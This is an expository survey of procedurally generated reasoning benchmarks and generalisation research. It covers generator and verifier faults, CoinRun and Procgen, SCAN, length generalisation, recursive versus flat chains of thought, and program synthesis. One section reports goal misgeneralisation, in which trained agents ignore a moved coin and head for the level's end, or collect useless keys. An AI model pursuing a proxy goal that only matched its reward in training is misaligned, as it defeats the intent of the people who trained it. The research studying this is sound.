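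Other generators choose the answer first and build the problem around it. To produce a calculus question, the program assembles a random function F, differentiates it and asks the model for a function with that derivative. If F is sin(x²), the question shows 2x·cos(x²). The program never has to integrate, which is harder than differentiating. It checks a reply by differentiating it and comparing the result with the function in the question.

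A Hamiltonian path is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one in a large network can take an impractical amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. The generator therefore builds a route first, by putting the points in a random order and adding a one-way connection from each to the next. It then scatters extra connections over the network. For Sudoku, it rearranges a solved grid and blanks out some cells.

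Starting from the answer guarantees a solution but narrows the range of questions. Every network in this test contains a Hamiltonian path, and every function in the calculus questions has an antiderivative that can be written down, so neither test measures whether a model recognises a problem without a solution. The Sudoku generator makes all its grids of a given size from one standard grid by swapping rows, swapping columns and relabelling digits, so it misses any grid that these changes can't produce. The construction can also reveal the answer. If the network had no extra connections, a model could find the path by following the only arrow leaving each point.

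### How constraints change the mix of questions

Constraints can skew a test even when each individual question is sound. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search question templates for the variations that models find hardest. They print one template from GSM-Symbolic, the set of refilled GSM8K questions. In it, a cook peels N1 shrimps (or another food) a minute and sautés N2 of them in T minutes, and the model has to say how long she needs to prepare a given total. The answer is

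total/N1 + (total/N2) × T.

If she peels 6 a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 180 to prepare, she needs 30 minutes for peeling and 60 for cooking, or 90 in all.

The template allows 12 values for N1 (4 to 15), 7 for N2 (20 to 50 in steps of 5), 16 for T (5 to 20) and 15 for the total (60 to 200 in steps of 10), which makes 12 × 7 × 16 × 15 = 20,160 settings. N1 and N2 must both divide the total to keep the numbers whole. The table shows how many pairs of N1 and N2 meet this condition for each total.

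| Total | Values of N1 that divide it | Values of N2 that divide it | Valid pairs | Share of valid settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 9.2% |
| 70 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6.1% |
| 90 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.9% |
| 120 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 16.0% |
| 140 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7.6% |
| 150 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9.2% |
| 160 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6.1% |
| 180 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 16.0% |
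| 200 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12.2% |
| 110, 130, 170, 190 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each of the 131 valid pairs can go with any of the 16 cooking times, which leaves 2,096 settings, about 10% of the original number. Totals of 120 and 180 each appear in 16% of these settings, compared with about 7% if all 15 totals were equally common. Four totals never occur. Peeling rates of 5 and 10 together account for 41% of valid settings, up from 17% before the rules, and rates of 11 and 13 no longer occur. Someone who read only the list of allowed values would think the test covered the missing ones.

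The mix also depends on how the program applies the rules. If it draws all four numbers evenly and starts again whenever they break a rule, it produces the shares in the table. If it first chooses evenly among the 11 possible totals and then picks values of N1 and N2 that fit, each total appears in 9% of questions. A model that is right 90% of the time when the total is 120 or 180 and 60% of the time otherwise would score about 70% with the first method and 65% with the second, although both can produce the same questions. A tester can find such effects by generating a large sample and tabulating every variable before and after the constraint check.

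A rule that discards few combinations of values can still exclude an important case. FinChain, a set of templates for financial problems, includes a question about a company's cash payments for tax. The payment equals the tax expense minus the increase in taxes still owed. The template's only rule is that taxes owed at the end of the year must be at least as high as at the start. With the value ranges that Mondorf and colleagues print, this rule discards just 5% of the possible pairs of starting and ending amounts. But it excludes every case in which taxes owed fall, so the template never tests whether a model adds the decrease to the expense.

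### Many tasks, an old benchmark or whole datasets

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators, each with a verifier, for tasks from algebra and logic to games. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of setting. Difficulty parameters control size, such as the number of points in a network. Structural parameters control properties such as the depth of a proof, and stylistic parameters change the presentation, such as variable names. Because these are separate, a tester can change one at a time and see which change lowers the score.

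The library's developers tested models on an easy and a hard version of each task. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, they report drops of 72% on code tasks and 34% on network problems. They take such drops as a sign that models may have learned solution templates instead of robust strategies. However, many of the hard versions are also much longer, and small error rates add up over a long answer, as they do in long sums. For example, one task asks for the numbers in a square grid in spiral order. The easy grids have at most 100 numbers and the hard ones have between 625 and 2,500. A model that copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time would get a 100-number grid entirely right in 90% of cases and a 2,500-number grid in only 8%.

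*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) imitates an existing benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most puzzles have only three to five examples. Moffitt wrote a separate generator for each of the 400 training puzzles in the first version of ARC, trying to keep the sizes, colours and other properties of the originals.

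In one of these puzzles, the input has three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15-by-15 cyan background. The output adds a green border to each rectangle and colours the holes yellow. The generator first picks random positions and sizes, starting again if rectangles overlap, and then paints the input and output grids together. Because these steps are separate, a tester can also supply the parameters by hand, as Moffitt did to reproduce every original example. This shows that the painting code can produce the originals, but not how often the generator would produce anything like them from random parameters.

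An earlier generator for the same puzzles, RE-ARC, deliberately allows more variety, including different colours, grid sizes and numbers of rectangles. Moffitt ran solution programs from BARC, another ARC project, on examples from both generators. The programs had a success rate of 100% on ARC-GEN's examples and 3.7% on RE-ARC's. ARC-GEN's narrower range suits a test of whether a system can solve the original puzzles, while RE-ARC's wider range is more useful for an outside-range test. But widening the range means deciding how the rule applies to cases the original examples never show, such as whether a blue rectangle should also get a border when every rectangle in the examples is pink.

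*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) generates whole research datasets, with folders, files and tables. It first draws one of 780 scientific subfields at random. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, then invents a project in that subfield, including its hypotheses, variables and folder structure. The model also chooses probability distributions for some columns and writes short Python functions that calculate other columns from those. A program uses the distributions and functions to fill the tables. Another program, which has access to the details of how the data were generated, writes questions and calculates their answers.

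A typical question asks for the median of one column across selected files and rows. Some questions have no answer because no rows meet the conditions, or because the column contains categories and so has no median. The program can identify these questions because it generated the data, whereas with published studies an expert would have to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. These cases cover only some of the ways real data can be inadequate, and Bentham and Srikumar call their notion of unanswerability specific to the benchmark.

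Five models answered 500 questions, using tools to inspect and analyse the files. GPT-5.4 did best with 49.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 43.7%. The published margin of ±0.2 points is too small to include the uncertainty from using only 500 questions, which is about ±4.4 points at 95% confidence. No model exceeded 50% on these questions, but that may not hold for everything the generator can produce. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both identified more than 80% of the unanswerable questions, and more than 80% of the questions they called unanswerable really were. The three smaller models often gave answers to questions that had none.

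When a generator uses a language model, the seed is less reliable for recreating the same test. Bentham and Srikumar warn that reproducing the files exactly also requires the same software versions and hardware, which they list with their code.

### Finding faults in the questions

Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to write generators, but found it hard to maintain quality without human intervention. They had trouble getting unambiguous templates, problems that were both valid and varied, and verifiers that could handle the many forms a reply might take. Generators written by people have similar faults. According to Moffitt, nearly a third of the puzzle generators in BARC have been shown to produce incorrect results.

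If a generator produces a problem without a solution and the verifier expects one, every model fails. This happened in 2025 with some River Crossing puzzles given to reasoning models. Building each problem from its answer prevents this. Otherwise, the tester can run a solver on every instance and discard those it can't solve, though this also removes hard problems if the solver runs out of time. Ideally, someone other than the generator's author writes the solver from the task description alone, because a person who has misunderstood a rule will probably repeat the mistake in both programs. Moffitt's comparison with solution programs from two other projects is a check of this kind.

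Ambiguity is harder for a program to detect, because the text can be ambiguous even when the hidden parameters are clear. In Reasoning Gym's shortest-path task, the instructions are first to give a sequence of directions and then to find the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", but "3" is also a valid answer to the question as written.

Making the language more natural can introduce ambiguity too. Bentham and Srikumar had three language models reword their questions. One original question selected files where the pH was 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0, but Gemma 3 changed this to acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would also include 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7% on the original questions, 41.9% on the versions by GPT-OSS 20B and 27.8% on those by Gemma 3. A tester who didn't check the rewording might blame Claude for the whole 16-point drop on Gemma 3's versions. Bentham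 and Srikumar therefore compared 50 questions with their reworded versions by hand, and judged 96% of GPT-OSS's versions equivalent in meaning. People can also answer a sample of the final questions without seeing the key, which may reveal a second reading that the generator's author missed.

Near-duplicates can make a test look larger or newer than it is. Stojanovski and colleagues write that their method ensures no two instances are identical, but this can't be true of every task. By default, the prime factorisation task uses whole numbers from 2 to 1,000 in a fixed sentence, so it has only 999 possible questions. If each is equally likely to be drawn, 1,000 training questions will include about 63% of the possible test questions. The first check is to count the possible instances, or estimate the number from how often instances repeat in a large sample. A program can then convert each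 instance to a standard form before comparing it with the others. For example, two Sudoku puzzles that differ only by swapping the 1s and 2s should count as the same puzzle.

A higher difficulty setting may not produce a harder problem. Zeng and colleagues design their settings so that every easier problem is part of some harder one. For example, anyone who can sort every list of eleven numbers can sort every list of ten, because adding a new smallest number to a list of ten makes it a list of eleven. But a random problem at a higher level isn't necessarily harder. In the calculus task, difficulty is the number of symbols in the hidden function, so x + 1 + 1 + 1 has a higher difficulty than sin(x·x), even though its derivative is just 1.

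Some of Reasoning Gym's settings have more obvious faults. The easy and hard versions of one task, splitting a word into palindromes, are identical. Another task is to count the 1s in a number's binary form. Its easy version uses numbers up to about 2.1 billion, while its hard version stops at 100 million. If the program is equally likely to pick any number in the range, half the easy numbers have 31 binary digits, but no hard number has more than 27. Before using a setting as a measure of difficulty, the tester can run several models at each level to see whether accuracy falls as the level rises, or count the steps a standard solver needs.

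Levels also can't be compared between tasks. Zeng and colleagues raised a task's level whenever the model they were training solved at least 90% of that task's current hardest problems. After 400 training steps, the highest levels reached on different tasks ranged from 0 to 12.

### Finding faults in the verifier

When a problem has several correct answers, a verifier that compares replies with one stored answer will reject the others. The calculus verifier avoids this by differentiating the reply, so it accepts both sin(x²) and sin(x²) + 5. A Sudoku puzzle with too few clues can also have more than one solution. The generator can discard such a puzzle when a solver finds a second solution, or the verifier can accept any grid that follows the rules. In the second case, the verifier must also check that the grid keeps the original clues, because otherwise it would accept one memorised grid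 for every puzzle of that size.

A verifier can also be too lenient. For the financial templates, Mondorf and colleagues accept any answer within about 1% of the right one. Suppose a company's tax expense is $40,000 and its taxes owed rise from $8,000 to $8,100. The right answer is $39,900, but a model that ignored the change and answered $40,000 would also pass. This shortcut would pass in about 2% of the template's valid settings. The share could be larger with other number ranges, so testers should run answers from plausible wrong methods through the verifier and record how many pass.

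Benchmark designers should also test the answer checker with correct answers in different formats. Mondorf and colleagues take the last number in a reply as the model's answer. If the expected answer to a cooking question were 90 minutes and a model replied "90 minutes, or 1.5 hours", the program would read 1.5 and mark it wrong. The prompt makes this less likely by asking for the final number after a special marker, but some remaining errors could be failures to follow the format rather than mistakes in arithmetic.

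When the reply is a program, a few test cases can't establish that it is correct. Google's 2025 Code Golf Championship asked for the shortest programs that solve the 400 ARC puzzles, and a program could have passed the original examples by storing their answers. The organisers therefore used ARC-GEN to produce 100,000 examples, an average of 250 per puzzle, and required programs to get all of them right. Storing that many answers would make a program too long to compete. Rare errors can still go undetected, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs has about an 8% chance of passing 250 independent random examples.

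## Models trained on a known part of the generated range

When researchers train a model on a generator's output, they know which settings the training instances had, so they can say exactly how the test instances differ. They can test the model on new instances from the same range of settings, or hold one setting constant in training and change it in testing. Most of these experiments use small models, because each comparison takes several training runs.

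### Game-playing agents and new levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In the late 2010s, agents in the most common benchmarks were trained and tested on the same video game levels, so they could get a high score by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a generator. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Each seed produces one level, so the researchers could train agents on some seeds and test them on others.

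Nine agents trained for 256 million steps each. Eight had limited sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level every time. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best, having played about 2 million of the 4.3 billion levels that the seeds allow, so only about one test level in 2,000 could have been familiar. Larger networks, random masking of parts of the image and occasional random actions all improved scores on new levels.

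*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. In its standard test of generalisation, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game and then plays levels from the game's full distribution. The researchers varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the generalisation gap.

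The size of the gap can mislead on its own. In some games it was small only because the agents did badly on both training and new levels. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size, although a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set gives an agent easier levels to learn from before it can manage the difficult ones.

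In another Procgen experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order. Completing a level took the agent to the next one, and any failure ended the attempt. This was close to how researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. The agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became competent at the first several. Their training scores rose steadily, but when the researchers then chose the levels at random, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

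Procgen's standard test draws its levels from the same range as training, so whatever the generator keeps constant in training is also constant in the test. A high score shows that the agent can handle new layouts of that kind. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and Khalifa (2018) went further by training agents on generated levels and testing them on levels designed by people. For some games, the agents coped with new generated levels, but their success on the human-designed ones depended heavily on the generator's design.

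### A goal that matched the reward only in training

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then tested them with the coin in random places within reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

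The training score could not have revealed the problem. Suppose one agent heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end. As long as the coin is at the end, both agents collect it in the same levels and get the same score, even on extra levels from the same generator. The two agents can be distinguished only on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

Levels with a moved coin also have little effect on an average score if they are rare. Suppose a share ε of levels has a moved coin, and an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in a share b of those. If this agent and one that seeks the coin both complete every level, the first scores ε(1−b) lower. With ε = 2% and b = 55%, the difference is 0.9 points. A tester who averaged over all levels would hardly notice it, so the moved-coin levels need a separate score. In training, however, even rare levels can make a difference.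 When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the tests.

The separate score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.6-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see.

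They also propose a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure, which compares two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is a program that follows fixed responses without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the changed environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). The researchers calculated both in a small grid world. An agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck after its starting point moved had a probability of about 7%. The calculation is impractical for larger environments, so for the video games they inferred a plausible goal from the agents' behaviour.

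Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't heading for it, but doesn't show what the agent is heading for instead. In ordinary levels, an agent that moves right also approaches the end wall. To separate these two goals, the researchers let agents pass through the wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and went through.

Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze game were then offered a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training data don't determine which choice is correct, since "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" both fit every training maze. The experimenter has to decide which rule was intended before calling the result a failure.

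Agents can learn a misleading goal even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly during training. In one game, agents collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest is rewarded. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped agents get more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

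Variety in training helps agents generalise, but the amount needed differs from game to game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agents learned to go to coins anywhere in a level. Mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large.

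### New combinations of familiar words

Researchers who train language models on a generated task can also choose what to leave out of training. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. A small grammar produces every command from 13 words. Because the full set is known, an experimenter can remove a chosen group of commands from training and use it as the test.

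The models were recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. The table gives the highest average accuracy any version reached on each test.

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
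| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. But almost every part of a test command had occurred in training, and only the combination was new.

The networks did much better on "turn left" than on "jump", although the training data included each command on its own many times. The action of turning left also occurred in many other training sequences, because it is part of the answer to commands such as "walk left". The jumping action occurred only as the answer to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%. It was 77.8% with 16 added commands and 88.4% with 32. They conclude that the networks had not learned a general rule for "twice", because such a rule would apply to a new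 verb immediately.

The networks may have failed on the length split only because they stopped too early. To check, the researchers made them produce the right number of actions. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explained much of the failure but not all of it. Even with this help, accuracy fell from about 96% on commands that needed 24 actions to 23% on those that needed 48.

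One weakness of the "jump" test is that a network that has seen "jump" only by itself has little evidence that the word works like "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) proposed splits that combine familiar words in new contexts, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these splits produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but *Rearranging the Familiar* still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

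*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned the SCAN task itself. It found that well-tuned networks with attention (a mechanism for picking out the relevant input words) generalised to some degree, and that simpler networks did better. Some were accurate even without access to the actions they had already produced, which is seldom possible in real language tasks. The paper therefore proposed reversing SCAN, so that the model has to work out the command from the actions.

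These results are for recurrent networks from 2017 and 2018, which transformers have since largely replaced. The method of choosing what to leave out of the training data has stayed relevant longer than the scores.

### Why length generalisation works for some tasks

Length generalisation is the ability to learn a rule from short inputs and apply it to inputs longer than any in training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines it for a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of 0s and 1s. The learner receives all strings up to length N with their correct values, and succeeds if the rule it returns agrees with f on strings of every length. The length complexity of f is the smallest N for which the learner succeeds at that N and every larger N.

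A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of its states it is in. If an automaton with c states can compute a function, an ideal learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with its training data can learn that function from strings of length up to 2c − 2. For example, checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s takes two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough.

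Context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, are much harder. The ideal learner will eventually find the right grammar, but no procedure can calculate from the grammar's size how long the training strings must be. The proofs also cover some functions related to transformers. For one class of two-layer functions, the proof guarantees that training inputs of length T^O(K) are enough, where T is the function's numerical precision and K is its number of attention heads. This length grows very quickly with K, so even an ideal learner might need training inputs that are too long to be practical.

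A simple rule that fits the training data can also be wrong. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that accepts strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data is the 31 strings with up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings fits all the training data and may be shorter than the intended rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

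A standard result in learning theory explains why this kind of mistake does not show up in a same-range test. Suppose the true rule takes k bits to describe and the learner picks the simplest rule that fits n random examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate on inputs from the training distribution is at most 0.7%. The bound does not apply to inputs from outside that distribution, so the learner could be wrong on all of them.

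Real transformers don't search through rules in order of simplicity. Chen and colleagues report that transformers trained from scratch generalise to longer inputs on some algorithmic tasks but appear to fail on most. They cite a 2023 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that success depends on whether the task has a short program in RASP-L, a programming language meant to reflect the operations a transformer can perform. In Voigt and colleagues' version of this idea, a method that works at every length has to use less of the model's capacity than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

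This would explain why how a task is written matters so much. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. If the digits are written in reverse, the model can work out each digit from one column and the carry from the previous column. Different ways of encoding position and space to write down intermediate steps have also helped.

### Length learned from a related task

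A model can also learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training at the same time on related tasks with longer inputs. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with small transformers in *Extrapolation by Association*. In one experiment, the main task was adding numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. The two related tasks used numbers of up to 32 digits, and each covered part of addition. One was adding each column without carrying, and the other was marking where a carry occurs. Models trained only on the main task generally failed beyond 16 digits. Models trained on the related tasks as well could add longer numbers, often up to the length used in those tasks.

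The researchers saw similar transfer when models learned to copy or alter strings and to find paths through mazes. A bigger maze grid would have introduced square labels that the model had never seen, so they kept the grid at 8 × 8 and changed how many of its squares belonged to the maze. A lower score on larger mazes therefore couldn't come from unfamiliar labels.

Practice on long inputs in another task was not enough by itself. Training models to copy the first of two long numbers did not help them add numbers longer than those in their addition training, and training them to reverse long strings did not help them copy long strings. Results also varied noticeably between five runs that used the same data but different random starting values, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell within a single run. An experimenter who trained only one model could therefore have concluded either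 that transfer works or that it doesn't.

Earlier training on ordinary text had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took versions of the language model SmolLM-360M saved at different stages of this training, then trained each one the same way on reversed addition. The model scored close to zero on this task beforehand. Versions with more of the earlier training did better on sums longer than those they had been trained on. So if an experimenter teaches a pretrained model addition with 16-digit sums, its success at 20 digits may depend on earlier training text that the experimenter did not choose.

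### Recursive models and flat chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called a chain of thought. In a flat chain, all the steps stay in one growing text that the model can see. A recursive model starts a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back. Yang and colleagues compared the two on expressions such as

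add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)),

keeping only the last digit of each result. The sum of squares gives 3, doubling 4 gives 8, and the final answer is 1. Written out in full, this calculation takes 100 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The flat model learned from all 100 together. The recursive model learned from 11 shorter pieces, and while working out 2² it didn't see the rest of the calculation.

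Both models had the same six-layer design and trained on the same expressions. Both became nearly perfect on new expressions from the same distribution, but the flat model needed more training examples than the recursive model.

For the outside-range tests, the researchers measured the length of the written-out calculation, because a short expression can require a long calculation. For instance, one function adds the numbers from n down to 1 by calling itself for each number. In the main length test, training calculations had at most 595 tokens. The table shows the share of correct final answers for calculations shorter and longer than this limit.

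| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a single-digit answer would be right about 10% of the time, so the flat model did little better than guessing at twice the training length. Some of the recursive model's errors on the longest calculations came from subproblems that were longer than any in training. Without those cases, its accuracy in the last row was 85.0%.

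A second test varied depth, the number of nested calls open at once. Training included calculations up to depth 10, and the test went deeper. The flat model's accuracy fell steadily with depth, while the recursive model's stayed high. No subproblem text in this test was longer than those in training, so the recursive model's result more cleanly measures how it handles extra nesting.

Yang and colleagues argue that the flat model fails because it relies on patterns elsewhere in the text that happen to fit the training data. The length test alone can't establish this. Both models had separate learned parameters for each position in a text, and the flat model had little or no training on positions far beyond the 595th, so it might have failed there whatever rule it had learned. The recursive model mostly avoided this problem because each subproblem starts a new text at position one.

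The researchers therefore planted misleading cues and tested whether the models used them. In one experiment, the answer was the last digit of z⁴ + y, where z was the result of an earlier subproblem. In training, they chose y so that the answer always equalled z. For example, if z is 3, z⁴ is 81, so y has to be 2 for the sum to end in 3. The flat model could see z in the earlier steps and copy it. In the test, y was random. If z is 3 and y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying z would still give 3.

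The flat model scored 100% on new questions with the training pattern and 7.0% after the change, when it gave the copied answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which received only the last digit of z⁴ at that stage, scored 87.3% after the change. Across six such experiments, the flat model's accuracy after the change was between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer matching the cue in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model scored at least 86%.

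These experiments are much stronger evidence of shortcuts than the length test, because the wrong answers follow the planted cue and the calculations did not need to be longer. They resemble the CoinRun experiment, in which two rules also fit the training data equally well. But the researchers chose cues that only the flat model could see, and left out versions in which the recursive model could have learned the same shortcut. The results show that hiding a misleading cue stops a model from using it, but a recursive model could still rely on a cue within the subproblem it is solving.

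### New frequencies and new structures in programs

A test can fall outside the training range in ways other than length and depth. In their program-synthesis experiments, Voigt and colleagues measure novelty more generally, as distance from the training data. They listed about 7 million different formulas with one variable, x, and at most six operations such as addition, division or sine. A model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that reproduces them all. The scores here are the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

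The researchers measure the distance between formulas in two ways. Structural distance compares the parts that make up two formulas. Behavioural distance compares the shapes of their graphs after rescaling, so x and x + x count as identical even though they are built differently and give different outputs.

To test density generalisation, in which only the frequencies change, they built three training sets of a million formulas. They spread the formulas evenly over the range of structures in one set and over the range of behaviours in another, and designed a third, "diverse" set to cover both. They then trained a model on each set and tested it on all three kinds of sample.

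| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise their results as showing that diverse training raises out-of-distribution accuracy from about 10% to about 19%. The two figures come from separate models trained on different data. The clearest comparison is on the structure test, which was out-of-distribution for both the behaviour-trained model (10.6%) and the diverse one (19.5%). The gap was smaller on the behaviour test, where the structure-trained model scored 13.2% and the diverse model scored 18.9%.

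The diverse model did worse on the behaviour test, however, scoring 18.9% against 30.5% for the model trained on that distribution. The table also shows that scores on familiar data can rank models in the wrong order. If each model had taken only the test that matched its training, the behaviour-trained model would have come first, although it was the worst of the three on both other tests.

To test support generalisation, the researchers found the centre of the formulas under each measure of distance. They trained a model on formulas from the 80% nearest the centre, then tested it on unseen formulas from that region and from the remaining 20%. When distance was measured by behaviour, the model solved 13.1% in both regions. When it was measured by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% inside the training region to 13.0% outside it. The paper reports this drop of about 6 percentage points as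 "over 30%", which is a relative figure.

Each test had 1,000 formulas, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The structural drop is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the equal scores for behaviour are consistent with a real difference of up to about 3 points. Difficulty, rather than novelty, could also explain the structural drop, because formulas far from the centre may be harder for any model to find, even one trained on similar formulas. Training a second model on the outer region and testing it there would help to separate novelty from difficulty.

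The researchers also measured how far each test formula was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the formulas that models solved were on average closer to the training set than those they failed on. On the diverse test, where almost every formula had a close neighbour, the formulas that the diverse model solved were about as close to the training set as those it failed on. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", filling in between programs they have already seen. But long, complicated formulas may be harder to find and also further from their neighbours, so a better test would compare solved and unsolved formulas of similar length.

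Larger models did better in every test, but each gain of the same size required multiplying the computation. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures grew wider. All these models were small, with two to eight layers, and they wrote the formula without intermediate steps. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large commercial models score highly on coding benchmarks because their training data contain something close to almost every problem. The experiments make this plausible but can't confirm it, because the commercial models' training data are not public.

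## Puzzles of adjustable size for pretrained reasoning models

The training range of a large pretrained model is usually unknown, so many researchers make one kind of puzzle larger step by step and record where the model stops solving it. The best-known example is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which started a public dispute over whether the models or the test caused the failures.

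### Four puzzles with a size setting

The Apple team studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They first compared these with standard models on mathematics benchmarks, letting both generate the same total amount of text. Both did about equally well on an older benchmark, MATH-500. Reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024, a competition exam, and further ahead on AIME 2025. The gap may have widened because the newer exam needed more reasoning, or because fewer of its questions were in the training data. People had done better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while the models did worse, which suggests contamination. Because the researchers could not tell from the exams which explanation was right, they turned to puzzles.

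| Puzzle | Task | Size n | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, using forward slides and jumps | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to n |
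| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The prompt explained the rules and asked for a complete list of moves. A simulator then played through the list and accepted any legal route to the goal, even one longer than necessary. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and every model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

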